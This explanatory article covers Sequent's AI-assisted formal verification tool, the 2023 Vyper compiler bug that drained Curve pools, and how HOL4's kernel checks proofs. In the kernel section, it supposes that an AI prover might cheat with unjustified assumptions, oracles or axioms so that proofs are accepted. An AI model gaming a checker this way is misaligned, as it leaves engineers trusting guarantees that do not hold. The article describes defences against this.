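# Sequent: the startup backed by Jaan Tallinn to prove mathematically that code is safe

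## What is Sequent, and what did it announce in November 2026?

Sequent is a London startup that makes a tool for proving mathematically that software obeys stated safety rules. The tool, Alan, uses AI to search for a proof, and HOL4, a separate program that doesn't use AI, checks every step. On 25 November 2026 the company announced $2.2 million in pre-seed funding, usually the first money a startup takes from professional investors. Frachtis, a small cryptocurrency fund, co-led the round with Metaplanet, the investment firm of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Charles Cooper is Sequent's chief executive and Ramana Kumar is its chief technology officer. Its first paying customer is Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange.

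Sequent uses formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program satisfies a stated property in every case the model of the program covers. The method is decades old but little used. Dina (2026), in *London startup Sequent raises $2.2M to mathematically prove code safe*, reported on the news site The Next Web that writing a proof by hand takes specialists months or years, which has confined the method to fields such as aircraft controls. Sequent is betting that AI can now do most of that work. It is starting with smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain that hold and move money according to rules in their code.

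### The investors

The headline of Tech.eu's *Anthropic backer Jaan Tallinn backs Sequent* (2026) mentions Anthropic because Tallinn led the AI company's Series A, or first major funding round, in 2021. His firm, Metaplanet, is the investor in Sequent. In July 2023, Metaplanet also led a $6 million pre-seed round for Fabric Cryptography, a startup designing a chip for zero-knowledge proofs (Fortune, 2023). These proofs let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, and they have little in common with Alan's proofs beyond the name.

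Frachtis is younger. Xavier Meegan, formerly chief investment officer of the blockchain company Chorus One, launched it from Lisbon in June 2025 with $20 million for pre-seed and seed rounds in consumer apps and AI, according to Blockworks' *Ex-Chorus One CIO launches $20M crypto fund*. Tech.eu's *Ex-Chorus One CIO Xavier Meegan launches $20M crypto fund Frachtis* (2025) reported that the fund had by then backed eight projects, including two in AI infrastructure. Meegan said at the time that crypto had entered an era of consumer apps. Sequent's proof tool is for programmers, so the company presumably counts among the fund's AI investments.

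Sequent's valuation in the deal, each investor's share of the $2.2 million and the number of people who work there do not appear to be public. If an engineer costs the company $180,000 a year in total, $2.2 million would pay for six engineers for two years.

### The founders and their first customer

Cooper leads Vyper, one of the two main languages for writing smart contracts on Ethereum, the most widely used public blockchain that runs them. Kumar worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind and co-created CakeML, a compiler, which is a program that translates source code into the instructions a computer runs. CakeML has a proof of correctness that reaches down to those instructions. The two came together after a bug in Vyper's compiler let attackers drain more than $60 million from Curve and other projects in July 2023. Kumar offered to help prove the compiler correct, Dina reported, and the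 company grew out of that work.

Kumar (2024) presented Verifereum, an open-source project for verifying Ethereum applications, in a talk of the same name to a workshop of HOL4 users. He had drafted most of a mathematical model of the machine that runs Ethereum's programs. He was still trying to prove that the model passed one very simple test, and he listed verifying a simple contract as a next step. On his last slide, he wrote "Possibly starting a company" and described Verifereum as an alternative or complement to auditing, in which paid experts read a contract's code and report what they find.

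The Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the blockchain's development, then funded part of the work with a grant. According to Verifereum's *vyper-hol*, the grant covered a formal semantics for a subset of Vyper, meaning a mathematical definition of what every program in that part of the language does. At an Ethereum conference in April, nearly eight months before the funding news, Cooper (2026) presented the model in *Formal Verification and the Holy Grail of Software Correctness* as the basis for a verified compiler and for proofs about individual contracts. Verifereum's models are open to anyone. Alan, the company's commercial product, uses the same checker, HOL4.

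The website of the Foundation for Verified Software, established in 2026, also lists Cooper as a co-founder and Kumar as a board member. The foundation describes itself as the public-interest counterpart to commercial verification efforts and plans to look after free tools and award grants. Its site does not mention Sequent.

Curve is a Sequent customer, which is some evidence of demand for Alan, though weaker evidence than a customer with no ties to Sequent would provide. Sequent has used Alan to prove that, in one type of Curve's pools (contracts that hold depositors' tokens for others to trade against), no user can take more than a set limit from depositors. Curve therefore has a real use for the tool. But it was also one of the victims of the 2023 attack, and it depends on the language that Sequent's chief executive maintains. Few other businesses have as direct a reason to pay for this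 proof.

### How a proof differs from a test

Programmers mostly find mistakes by testing: they run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with what they expected. A small example shows what this can miss. Suppose a smart contract keeps a table of how many tokens each account owns, and a function called "transfer" moves an amount *v* from a sender to a receiver. The programmer has written it in four steps:

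1. Read the sender's balance and the receiver's balance.
2. Stop if *v* is larger than the sender's balance.
3. Write the sender's old balance minus *v* into the sender's entry.
4. Write the receiver's old balance plus *v* into the receiver's entry.

A tester gives Alice 100 tokens and Bob 50, sends 30 from Alice to Bob, and finds balances of 70 and 80, which still total 150. The tester can try a thousand other amounts between Alice and Bob and the total will never change. Then Alice sends 30 tokens to herself. The function reads her balance of 100 twice, writes 70 into her entry, and then overwrites it with 130, which gives her 30 tokens that didn't exist before.

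Now suppose someone tries to prove that no transfer ever changes the total. Call the two old balances *a* and *b*. After the transfer they are *a* − *v* and *b* + *v*, and

(*a* − *v*) + (*b* + *v*) = *a* + *b*.

That one line covers every amount and every pair of balances. Brute-force testing could never do this, because standard Ethereum tokens use 256-bit whole numbers, which allow about 10^77 possible values for *v* alone. But the line is valid only if *a* and *b* are stored in different entries of the table, and nothing in the four steps guarantees this. The programmer cannot complete the proof without handling the case where sender and receiver are the same account.

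It also needs *b* + *v* to fit into 256 bits. Otherwise the machine's arithmetic would wrap round to a small number, and the receiver would lose almost everything. For two different accounts, the sum always fits if the total of all balances does, because step 2 ensures that *v* is at most *a*, so *b* + *v* is at most *a* + *b*, which is at most the total.

A person working on paper could overlook either point, as the programmer did. A proof checker guards against such oversights. It is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic, and HOL4 is a long-established example. A step that assumes the two accounts are different without justification fails the check, whether a professor or an AI model wrote the proof.

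"No transfer changes the total" is a specification, a precise statement of what a program must or must not do, and a proof shows that the program meets it. Sequent's customers begin with rules in plain language. Dina's example is that no user may withdraw more than their balance. Written out in full, the rule is that for every state the contract can reach, every user and every amount *v*, if the user's withdrawal of *v* succeeds, then *v* is no larger than that user's balance in that state. Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, wrote that "a proof is only as good as its rules." For example, a contract that refused every withdrawal and locked up everyone's money for good would satisfy this rule.

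The founders' own projects differ in how much they claim for formal verification. The home page of the Foundation for Verified Software opens with the slogan "Software that cannot fail." *Deep Verification*, a page in the documentation for Cooper's language, Vyper, gives a narrower description. It states that formal verification establishes only that a program satisfies a specified property within its formal model, and that most projects take the rest on trust, including the compiler and the accuracy of the model. The second description is the accurate one, and it also applies when news reports call code "proved safe".

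### Smart contracts and the machine that runs them

Kumar describes Ethereum as a shared decentralised computer. Thousands of machines around the world, called nodes, keep track of the same state and update it by the same fixed rules. The state consists of accounts, each with an address, a balance in ether (Ethereum's currency) and some storage. There are two kinds of account. A person's account has no code, and its owner signs instructions with a private key, which is a secret number. A smart contract's account has code but no private key, so only its code can move its money, and a mistake in that code can let the wrong person take it.

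To use a contract, a person signs a transaction that calls it with some data, such as a function name and an amount. The contract's code runs on that data and may call other contracts. Either all of the resulting changes to balances and storage take effect or none do. Every twelve seconds the network picks one node at random to propose the next block, which is an ordered batch of transactions. The other nodes run the same batch. The user pays a fee for each step of the computation.

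The Ethereum Virtual Machine, or EVM, is the part of Ethereum that executes contracts. It runs bytecode, a string of very simple instructions such as "add the top two numbers" or "write this value to storage". Hardly anyone writes bytecode by hand. Programmers write in Vyper or in Solidity, the other main language, and a compiler turns their source code into bytecode. People reading a contract usually study the source code, but the EVM runs only the compiled bytecode, so a compiler fault can make a contract vulnerable even if its source code is flawless.

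### Why smart contracts came first

One of the four reasons Kumar gave in 2024 for calling Ethereum a great domain for verification is that the platform is well specified. A proof about a program needs an exact account of the machine it runs on, and for most software nobody has one. A bank's server, for example, depends on an operating system, a database and a network, and no document fully specifies how any of them behaves. Ethereum needs to be specified exactly because nodes that computed different results would disagree about who owns what. Its developers therefore maintain an official test suite that all node software has to pass, and researchers can run a mathematical model on the same tests. Card and Marmsoler ran their own model of the EVM, built in a different theorem prover, on 25,000 cases from that suite.

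Smart contracts are also small, since longer code costs more to put on the blockchain. Their size matters a great deal when specialists write proofs by hand and still matters with AI, because the number of ways a program's parts can interact grows much faster than the program.

Sequent's reasons for starting here are commercial as well as technical. The Foundation for Verified Software puts the value held in Vyper contracts at more than $2 billion. Marmsoler, Brucker and Thornton (2026) cite the Parity Wallet bug, in which a single incorrectly initialised contract led to the destruction of $280 million worth of ether. Owners of contracts already spend heavily to avoid such losses, so Sequent is selling into an existing budget. By Kumar's figures, auditors charge thousands of dollars a day, and many projects offer between $100,000 and $10 million to anyone who reports a serious bug.

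Kumar's remaining reason is that contracts are immutable by default, so once the code is on the blockchain, changing it is costly and sometimes impossible. An online shop that finds a bug can patch its site, roll back the faulty orders and refund its customers, as Bankless pointed out, while money stolen from a smart contract is usually gone. Checking is therefore more useful before release, when a proof can still prevent the loss. A badly chosen rule also does more harm, since the contract that implements it may be just as hard to change.

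Tech.eu described smart contracts as Sequent's initial focus, and Cooper has wider ambitions. He argues that banks and governments have long protected their old code by keeping it private, that AI-powered attacks are weakening this protection, and that cheap proofs would give the advantage back to defenders. Banks and governments may well need proofs as much as smart contracts do, but of Kumar's four reasons, only the large sums at stake clearly apply to old banking software. That software runs to millions of lines on platforms without an exact definition, and a bank can often reverse a bad payment. Success with Curve's pools would therefore be fairly weak evidence that the same tool can handle a bank's systems.

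## How did a compiler bug drain Curve pools in 2023?

The bug that brought Cooper and Kumar together was in the part of Vyper's compiler that decides where a contract stores its data. Curve's programmers had put a lock on their pools so that nobody could make a deposit while a withdrawal was half finished. The compiler translated the lock wrongly, and on 30 July 2023 attackers used the error to take tokens worth tens of millions of dollars in a few hours.

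### Reentrancy and the lock against it

When one contract calls another, the caller pauses until the other finishes. The paused contract may be halfway through updating its records, and the other contract can call it again before the update is complete. Programmers call this reentrancy. It is dangerous because the new call uses out-of-date records. Even sending ether to a contract can trigger it, because the payment also runs that contract's code.

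Suppose a simplified pool holds 100 ether (ETH) and has issued 100 shares to its depositors. An attacker owns 50 of the shares, and other people own the rest. The pool's withdrawal function sends the money before it cancels the shares.

1. The attacker asks to cash in 50 shares. The pool works out 100 × 50/100 = 50 ETH and sends it, but has not yet cancelled the shares.
2. The payment runs the attacker's code, which immediately deposits the 50 ETH again. The pool issues new shares in proportion to what it already holds. It has 100 shares on record and only 50 ETH, so the attacker receives 100 × 50/50 = 100 new shares. With the old shares already cancelled, the answer would have been 50 × 50/50 = 50.
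3. The withdrawal resumes and cancels the 50 old shares.

| Moment | ETH in the pool | Shares on record | Attacker's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| After the payment | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| After the new deposit | 100 | 200 | 150 |
| After the cancellation | 100 | 150 | 100 |

The attacker now owns 100 of 150 shares, worth 66.7 ETH, and the other depositors' 50 ETH has shrunk to 33.3. If the attacker repeats the trick with all 100 shares, the others are left with 14.3 ETH.

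Vyper's post-mortem of the attack describes two defences. A programmer can write the function so that it updates all its records before it calls another contract. This doesn't always work, because some functions need the result of that call before they can finish. The other defence is a lock, a stored value that the function sets when it starts and clears when it ends. If the lock is already set, the function doesn't run.

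Vyper has included such a lock since one of its earliest versions. The programmer writes `@nonreentrant('lock')` above a function. The word in quotation marks is a key, and all functions with the same key are supposed to share one lock. In the example, the withdrawal would set the lock at step 1, so the deposit at step 2 would fail before issuing any shares. The attacker would leave with 50 ETH and no shares, and the other depositors would still have their 50 ETH.

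### What the compiler did wrong

A contract's storage is divided into numbered slots, and the compiler assigns slots to each variable and lock. Early versions of Vyper kept the locks far from everything else, at an offset of more than 16 million slots. Version 0.2.9 moved them to the first free slot after the variables, because smaller slot numbers produce shorter bytecode. The compiler then had to calculate exactly how many slots the variables took up.

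The compiler miscounted slots during a rewrite that ran from 2018 to 2023. For a while, a new part of the compiler placed the variables and an old part placed the locks, and the two parts counted slots differently. In version 0.2.14, a lock could share a slot with an ordinary variable. A user discovered this when the reentrancy tests for Yearn, an investment service built on Ethereum, began to fail. The lock on Yearn's deposits and withdrawals was sharing a slot with the management fee. Vyper's developers withdrew versions 0.2.13 and 0.2.14 shortly after releasing them.

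The repair introduced the bug that attackers later used. Version 0.2.15 put the locks at the front of storage and the variables behind them, which ended the overlap. But the old code had also checked whether a key already had a slot and, if so, reused it. The new code left out this check and gave each locked function the next free slot, whatever its key. Dina reports that Cooper accidentally introduced the flaw.

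BlockSec's *Curve Incident* (2024) shows the result on a test contract with two empty functions that share a key. After compilation with version 0.2.16, one function checked slot 0 and the other slot 1. In the first Curve pool to lose money, deposits used slot 0 and withdrawals used slot 2. A withdrawal therefore locked slot 2 but left slot 0 open, so an attacker could make a deposit before the withdrawal finished. The attacker could not start a second withdrawal during that time, because each function was still locked against itself.

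The flaw first appeared in late July 2021 and remained in versions 0.2.16 and 0.3.0. Version 0.3.1 removed it about four months later. Any contract compiled in between kept its faulty locks after the fix.

### Why tests and audits missed it

Vyper's post-mortem puts much of the blame on a missing test. Two functions share a key only to stop someone from entering one while the other is running. Vyper's developers had no test for that case until version 0.3.1, and a test that called the same function twice would not have caught the bug.

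The compiler's output was also misleading. It could print a list of which slot held what, but the list had room for only one entry per key, so each new lock's entry overwrote the previous one. Someone reading it saw a single lock and some unused slots. The developer who tried to fix this described it as "an optimization bug", meaning the compiler was wasting space. That first repair made the compiler crash on contracts that used a key more than once. A later repair gave every function with the same key the same slot and added the missing test.

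By the end of 2021, the bug was gone from new versions of Vyper. Its developers had not realised what the bug meant for contracts already in use, and they did not warn the owners. The fix was in Vyper's public code for 20 months before the attack, and anyone comparing versions could work out what had been wrong. *Benevolent hacker pulls back $5.4 million targeted in $52 million Curve Finance* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2023) quotes a post by a developer who thought the attackers had spent a long time searching deep in Vyper's release history.

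Auditors reviewed the compiler before the flaw appeared and after it was fixed. Ethereum Foundation's *Update on the Vyper Compiler* (2020) describes a preliminary security audit in autumn 2019, almost two years before the flaw existed. ChainSecurity's *Limited Code Review of the Vyper Compiler* (2023) is dated June 2023, seven weeks before the attack, and covers the latest version, in which the locks worked. ChainSecurity later wrote in its *Vyper reentrancy post-mortem (July 2023 Curve exploit)* that it had never reviewed the affected versions.

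An auditor reading the pool's source code would have had even less chance of finding the bug. The source put the same key on deposits and withdrawals, which was all the language required. To see the error, the auditor would have had to read the bytecode and notice that two slot numbers differed.

### The attacks of 30 July 2023

According to OSV's *GHSA-5824-cm3x-3c38* (2023), a security advisory, a contract with the faulty lock was vulnerable only if it also had a function that called an outside party before updating its records, and another function with the same key that would go wrong if it ran at that moment. Curve's older pools that paid out ether met both conditions. ForkLog's *Curve has returned 70% of funds stolen in last week's hack* reported that more than 450 pools were at risk, but the large losses came from four. Three held ether and a token meant to track its price, issued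 by the projects JPEG'd, Metronome and Alchemix. The fourth held ether and CRV, Curve's own token.

| Time (UTC) | Pool | Value taken, at that day's prices |
|---|---|---|
| 13:10 | JPEG'd | $11 million |
| 14:50 | Metronome | $3.4 million |
| 15:34 | Alchemix | $22.6 million |
| 19:08 | CRV | $19.3 million |
| 22:00 | CRV, by a rescuer | $5.4 million |

The attack on the JPEG'd pool followed the simplified example closely, with borrowed money. It began with a flash loan of 80,000 ETH, about $149 million. A flash loan is one that the borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction. If the borrower can't repay, the whole transaction is undone, so the lender asks for no security. The attacking contract then did the following:

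1. It deposited 40,000 ETH and received 32,431 shares.
2. It cashed in those shares for 34,316 ETH and 3,740 pETH, the JPEG'd token.
3. While the pool was still paying out, it deposited the other 40,000 ETH and received 82,182 shares, two and a half times as many as before for the same money.
4. It cashed in 10,273 of the new shares and received 47,507 ETH and 1,185 pETH.
5. It sold its pETH to the pool for 4,285 ETH, repaid the loan and kept 6,107 ETH.

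The attacker could empty most of the pool with an eighth of the new shares because Curve's withdrawal function also recorded the wrong total number of shares, which the simplified example leaves out. The function read the total at the start. At the end, it subtracted the cancelled shares from that old total and wrote the result back, which erased the new shares from the total. With the example's numbers, the recorded total would be 100 − 50 = 50, although 150 shares existed. The attacker could then cash in 50 shares for 100 × 50/50 = 100 ETH, which is everything in the pool. The transfer function that gave Alice 30 free tokens also wrote back an out-of-date number.

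The person who prepared the JPEG'd attack did not get the money. CertiK's *Vyper Incident Analysis* found that their transaction failed because a trading bot had paid a higher fee to run its own version first.

Security researchers soon noticed something odd. Chen, an auditor in the group that responded, gives an hour-by-hour account in *Vyper hack timeline*. Chen and others decompiled the JPEG'd pool, saw that the two locks were in different slots, and reproduced the fault in a small test contract. A colleague named Charles, presumably Cooper, helped confirm from the compiler's output which versions had the flaw. The group had a list of vulnerable versions just over two hours after its first suspicion.

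The group tried to keep the finding secret because the CRV pool was vulnerable and still full. The only way to rescue the money was to write its own attack and use it before anyone else did. But rumours were spreading, and at 16:44 Vyper announced the affected versions. (According to the transaction times, the Metronome and Alchemix thefts came before this announcement, although CertiK places them after it.) The group had two rescue programs by about 19:00. Someone else drained most of the CRV pool five minutes after the second program arrived. Chen thought that another half hour of secrecy could have saved $18 million.

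The group then worked out how to extract what remained in the pool, but was again too late. An anonymous trader, c0ffeebabe.eth, took the $5.4 million ten minutes before the group could, and gave it back to Curve.

### How much was lost, and who paid

Published totals for the attack range from $52 million to $73.5 million, partly because some subtract money that was returned. The amounts in the table add up to $61.7 million, which matches ForkLog's total from the data site DefiLlama and fits Dina's "more than $60 million". The table's total includes the $5.4 million that the rescuer took and returned. CertiK counted $69.3 million taken and $16.7 million returned, and reported the difference as a loss of $52 million. Card and Marmsoler's *Isabelle/EVM* cites CertiK for $52 million in "stolen funds", though CertiK gave that figure as the loss after returns.

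That explanation is incomplete. Quiroz-Gutierrez was already reporting a $52 million hack on 31 July, when only $5.4 million had been returned, so the figure may have started as an early count of the thefts. The sources also don't explain why the totals before returns differ. Prices moved a lot that weekend (CRV fell by more than 15% in a day), and the analysts may have counted different projects.

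Most of the money came back within about a week. CryptoNewz's *Curve Recoups 73% of Hacked Funds, Bolstering CRV Sentiment* (2023) cites the security firm PeckShield's count of $73.5 million stolen and $52.3 million returned. The attacker who took $22 million from Alchemix returned all of it, and a trading bot returned 90% of the ether taken from JPEG'd. The person who emptied the CRV pool at 19:08 kept about $19.7 million. Curve offered $1.85 million to anyone who could identify the attackers still holding money, according to The Block's *Curve Finance has recovered 70% of hacked funds, with distribution planned*.

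Curve's community covered the rest, voting in December 2023 to pay the depositors 71.8 million CRV from a community fund, released evenly over a year. Curve valued this at $42 million, and DL News' *Curve DAO agrees to $44m compensation for July hack victims* valued it at slightly more. Either figure is about twice what PeckShield had counted as missing. Much of the gap comes from how the plan, *Proposal to Recompensate LPs Affected by Curve Pool Exploit*, calculated losses. It compared what was in the pools just before the attack with what their owners had recovered, so it also covered money that trading bots had taken. For the CRV pool, it added rewards that depositors would have earned since July, and it converted everything at December prices. Depositors still carried some risk because CRV's price could fall during the year.

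### From the bug to a verified compiler

BlockSec describes the attack as the first time a compiler bug caused a significant financial loss on a blockchain. The pool's source code was correct by the rules of Vyper, so a proof about the source alone would not have revealed the error either. But if Curve's programmers had written the code to cancel the shares before sending the ether, the attack would have failed even with the broken lock. They relied on the lock because it was supposed to work under Vyper's rules.

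After the attack, some people called for formal verification of the compiler. Chen disagreed, arguing that an ordinary test could have caught the bug and that proofs are less useful for a fairly simple compiler like Vyper's. He has a point about the test, since two empty functions with a shared key are enough to expose the fault. But someone has to think of the test, and for four months and three releases nobody did. A proof that the compiler is correct would not have depended on anyone thinking of that test, because it has to show that every program the compiler accepts behaves, once translated, as the language's definition says. For the locks, this means showing that functions with the same key always use the same slot, which was false in version 0.2.15.

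Chen also thought the real oversight was that nobody asked, when the bug was fixed in 2021, which contracts it had already affected. That problem is harder to solve with mathematics, because proving the new compiler version correct would not have protected pools compiled with an old one.

CertiK had noted that Vyper offered no rewards to outsiders who reported bugs. In the post-mortem, Vyper's developers announced such rewards for all versions of the compiler, including past ones. They also announced that several audit firms would review old versions still used by contracts holding large sums, and promised a written specification of the language, partly to help with formal verification.

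Kumar's offer to help prove the compiler correct also came after the attack. The work began with Verifereum's models of the EVM and Vyper, because proving a translation correct requires an exact definition of both languages.

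## How does Alan get from a plain-language rule to a checked proof?

Sequent named Alan after Alan Turing. According to Dina, an engineer writes a rule in ordinary English, AI searches for a proof, and HOL4 accepts or rejects the proof.

The English rule has to be translated into a formula, because HOL4 works only with formulas. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that other AI verification tools also need someone to define formally how a program should behave before an AI system can prove that it does. A person or an AI model could write the formula. HOL4 will check a proof of whatever formula it receives, so an engineer still needs to read the formula and decide whether it expresses the intended rule.

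There appears to be no public information on which AI models Alan uses, the price of a proof or how often its searches fail. HOL4 is much better documented, and researchers have used and written about it for decades. Dina's example rule, that no user can withdraw more than their balance, is simple enough to prove by hand.

### The rule for a single withdrawal

Like the rule, the program has to be expressed in logic. Verifereum does this for Vyper with an interpreter, a mathematical function that takes a contract and a call and computes what the call does. HOL4 can run this function on an example and also prove theorems about what it does in every case.

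Suppose a contract lets people deposit ether and take it out again. A user asks to withdraw an amount *a*, and the contract does the following:

1. Read the user's balance, *b*.
2. Stop if *a* is larger than *b*.
3. Write *b* − *a* into the user's entry.
4. Send *a* to the user.

Suppose also that the contract has a working lock, so no other call can get in until the withdrawal has finished.

The simplest formal version of Dina's rule is that if a withdrawal of *a* succeeds, then *a* ≤ *b*. This is too weak. If the programmer had forgotten step 3, every withdrawal would still be within the recorded balance, and a user with 10 ether could take out 10 again and again. The rule also needs to give the new balance, *b*′:

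For every state of the contract, every user and every amount *a*, if the user's withdrawal of *a* succeeds, then *a* ≤ *b* and *b*′ = *b* − *a*.

The proof follows the code and has two cases. If *a* is larger than *b*, step 2 stops the call, so the withdrawal fails, and the rule covers only successful withdrawals. Otherwise *a* ≤ *b*, which is the first half of the conclusion. Step 3 then writes *b* − *a* into the user's entry, which gives the second half because step 4 doesn't change the entry and the lock stops anyone else from changing it during the payment.

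### From one call to any number of calls

Depositors want to know that nobody can take out too much, whether in one withdrawal or by making many calls in some clever order. Proving this requires an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every permitted operation preserves.

For one user, let *D* be the total deposited so far, *W* the total withdrawn and *B* the current balance. The invariant is

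*D* = *W* + *B*.

The contract itself stores only *B*. The other two numbers exist only in the proof, which adds them up from the list of calls. Here is what happens when a user deposits 10, withdraws 4, withdraws 6 and then asks for 1 more:

| Call | Deposited (*D*) | Withdrawn (*W*) | Balance (*B*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deposit 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Withdraw 4 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
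| Withdraw 6 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Withdraw 1 (fails) | 10 | 10 | 0 |

In every row, the first number equals the sum of the other two. To show that this is true for every possible table, mathematicians use induction. They prove that the property holds before the first call, and that if it holds before any call, it still holds afterward. These two steps cover sequences of calls of any length, because each row has the property if the row above does.

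Before the first call, all three numbers are zero, and 0 = 0 + 0. Now suppose *D* = *W* + *B* holds and someone makes another call:

- A deposit of *d* adds *d* to *D* and to *B*, so both sides of the equation grow by *d*.
- A successful withdrawal of *a* leaves *D* alone. The right-hand side becomes (*W* + *a*) + (*B* − *a*), which is still *W* + *B*.
- A failed call changes nothing, and neither does a call by another user, since this contract has no way to move money between accounts.

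A balance can't be negative, so a user's total withdrawals, *W*, can never exceed their total deposits, *D*, however many calls they make and in whatever order.

The withdrawal step depends on the single-call rule. The contract stores balances as unsigned 256-bit integers, which can't be negative, so 6 − 7 wraps round to 2^256 − 1. If a user with a balance of 6 could withdraw 7, they would end up with that enormous balance and the equation would fail. The (*B* − *a*) in the proof stands for ordinary subtraction only because *a* ≤ *B*. Deposits, like transfers, need the new balance to fit into 256 bits. In practice it always will, because all the ether in existence is only about 10^26 of the currency's smallest units. But the supply of ether isn't built into HOL4, so the proof has to include the limit as an explicit assumption or derive it from the model.

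Testing every possible sequence of calls is even less feasible than testing every possible single call, since three withdrawals have 2^768, or about 10^231, possible combinations of amounts. If the contract failed only when a user withdrew their exact balance, as in the fourth row of the table, a tester who picked amounts at random would almost never find the bug. An experienced tester would try that case on purpose, because bugs are common at boundaries. The proof covers every amount, including the exact balance, and it is no longer for a million calls than for three.

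### Where the search comes in

Finding the invariant is harder than checking it, which took a few lines of school algebra. Someone trying to prove the conclusion, *W* ≤ *D*, directly by induction would get stuck at the withdrawal step. They would know that *W* ≤ *D* before the call and that *a* ≤ *B*, and would need to show that *W* + *a* ≤ *D*, but nothing in those facts connects *B* with *D*. Those facts would allow a user who had deposited 10 and withdrawn 10 to still have a balance of 5. Withdrawing that 5 would raise *W* to 15 while *D* stayed at 10.

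The contract can never reach that state, but the induction still has to rule it out, which requires strengthening the statement from *W* ≤ *D* to *D* = *W* + *B*. Finding a stronger statement that every operation preserves is often the main creative step in a proof about a program. For a real contract with dozens of variables, the invariant may be a long list of conditions, and a single missing condition can block the proof.

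The rest of the work is more routine. *The HOL theorem-proving system* (Norrish, 2004) gives a small example, verifying part of an adder. The circuit takes three inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output the remainder when their sum is divided by 2. Norrish, one of HOL4's two main authors, described the circuit's two logic gates in HOL4 and entered the statement that the circuit is correct as a goal to prove. One command replaced the gates' names with their definitions, which left a smaller goal. A second command replaced true and false with 1 and 0, and HOL4's built-in arithmetic finished the proof.

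This circuit has only eight possible inputs, so testing all of them would have worked too. But people use HOL4 the same way on large problems. They enter a goal, try a command, look at what remains to be proved and try another. An AI model can enter the commands instead, and it gets the same feedback after every attempt. There appears to be no public information on whether Alan works command by command or writes whole proofs at once.

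The closest public parallel to Sequent's example uses a different proof checker, Lean. In *evm-smith*, leonardoalt had AI write a version of WETH directly in EVM bytecode, along with a proof. WETH is a contract that takes ether deposits and issues tokens that holders can exchange back for ether. The standard version has only 51 lines of code, according to the security firm Zellic, but many other contracts depend on it. The AI's version is 86 bytes long. Its proof shows that the contract stays solvent, meaning it always holds enough ether to cover its users' balances, even if someone calls it again in the middle of a withdrawal. Like the proof above, this proof uses an inductive invariant, and it contains no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step.

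The *evm-smith* result makes Sequent's account of Alan plausible for small contracts, but AI tools have needed a lot of help with such work. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an early trial of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, found that the agent could complete many complex proof steps by itself but needed a human "project manager".

### Why nobody has to trust the AI's judgement

Language models can write convincing arguments for false conclusions, and a second language model might accept them. HOL4 avoids this problem because its proofs are computations rather than prose arguments, and a faulty proof fails to produce a theorem.

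The design goes back to LCF, a system that Robin Milner, Mike Gordon and others began developing in 1972, which treated theorems as a protected type of data. In most programming languages, every value has a type, such as "number" or "text". HOL4 has an additional type for theorems, and only a small part of the program, the kernel, can create values of that type. The rest of HOL4 can read theorems, store them and pass them to the kernel, but can't alter them. ML, the language HOL4 is written in, enforces these restrictions.

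The kernel creates theorems by applying rules of inference. Norrish's simplified version has eleven rules. One takes any expression *t* and returns the theorem *t* = *t*. Another takes a theorem of the form *t* = *u* and a theorem *t*, and returns the theorem *u*. If an AI model supplies *t* = *u* with some theorem other than *t*, the rule reports an error and returns no theorem, however well the model explained the step.

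One of the rules lets the user assume any statement, but the kernel records each theorem's assumptions as part of the theorem. An AI model might try to cheat by assuming what the programmer of the "transfer" function did, that the sender and receiver of a token transfer are different accounts. It would only prove that "if the sender and receiver are different, the transfer doesn't change the total". The engineer asked for a proof about all transfers, so the goal would still be open.

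Eleven rules are very few for a proof about a real program, so HOL4's developers have built larger steps out of them. For example, the rule that gets from *x* = *y* to *f*(*x*) = *f*(*y*) is one line of code that calls two of the kernel's rules. Larger steps use that one, and so on up to commands like the ones in Norrish's adder proof. *Growing a Modular Framework for Modal Systems* (2025) describes HOL Light, a close relative of HOL4, as a tower of functions with the kernel at the bottom. Anyone can add to the tower, including an AI model. A badly written addition may crash or waste time, but it can't create a false theorem, because every theorem has to come from the kernel.

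There are two exceptions. HOL4 lets users add axioms, which it accepts without proof. In Norrish's slides, the function for adding axioms has the comment "eek" beside it. HOL4 can also import unchecked results from other programs, called oracles. The manual page HOL's *mk_oracle_thm* gives an example in which an oracle named "SimonSays" supplies the claim that every statement is true. One step later, HOL4 has the theorem "false", from which any statement can be proved.

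HOL4 attaches a tag to every imported result, and the tag passes to every theorem that depends on it. A theorem without a tag rests only on HOL4's own logic and on any axioms in use, which HOL4 can also list. Anyone accepting a proof from an AI system therefore needs to check that the theorem is the one they wanted, that it has no oracle tags, and that nobody has added an axiom. A short program can do the last two checks. These checks matter more with AI than with human users, because a system trained to get proofs accepted might well learn to use an oracle or an axiom if that counted as success.

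### Checking the checker

The kernel itself could contain a mistake. A person writing proofs might never run into it, but an AI system that tries thousands of variations is more likely to. Kumar worked on this problem long before Sequent existed. *HOL with Definitions* (2014), by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, argues that verifying a theorem prover is especially worthwhile because so many other proofs rely on it.

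They chose HOL Light, whose kernel is unusually small. *FASiM* (2020) puts it at about 400 lines of code. John Harrison, who wrote HOL Light, had already proved part of the kernel correct, but without the rules for introducing new definitions. Kumar and his co-authors added those rules. Their work went roughly as follows:

1. They defined in terms of set theory what it means for a statement in the logic to be valid.
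2. They proved that the rules of inference are sound, meaning that they lead from valid statements only to other valid statements.
3. They wrote the kernel's functions in logic, staying close to HOL Light's original code, and proved that the functions apply those rules correctly.
4. They used an automatic method to translate the functions into CakeML, the language whose compiler Kumar helped to verify. The method produces a proof that each translation is faithful.

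The last step dealt with a weakness in OCaml, the language of the original program. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) explains that some versions of OCaml allowed a program to change text after creating it, so someone could prove one theorem and then edit its text to state another. CakeML closed this loophole.

The soundness proof assumes a universe of sets that contains an infinite set. Kumar and colleagues checked the proof in HOL4, which has essentially the same logic as HOL Light, and Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent logic of this strength can't prove its own consistency. They therefore had to assume something that the logic can't prove. Mathematicians routinely accept this kind of assumption, and it is much less likely to be wrong than a few hundred lines of code.

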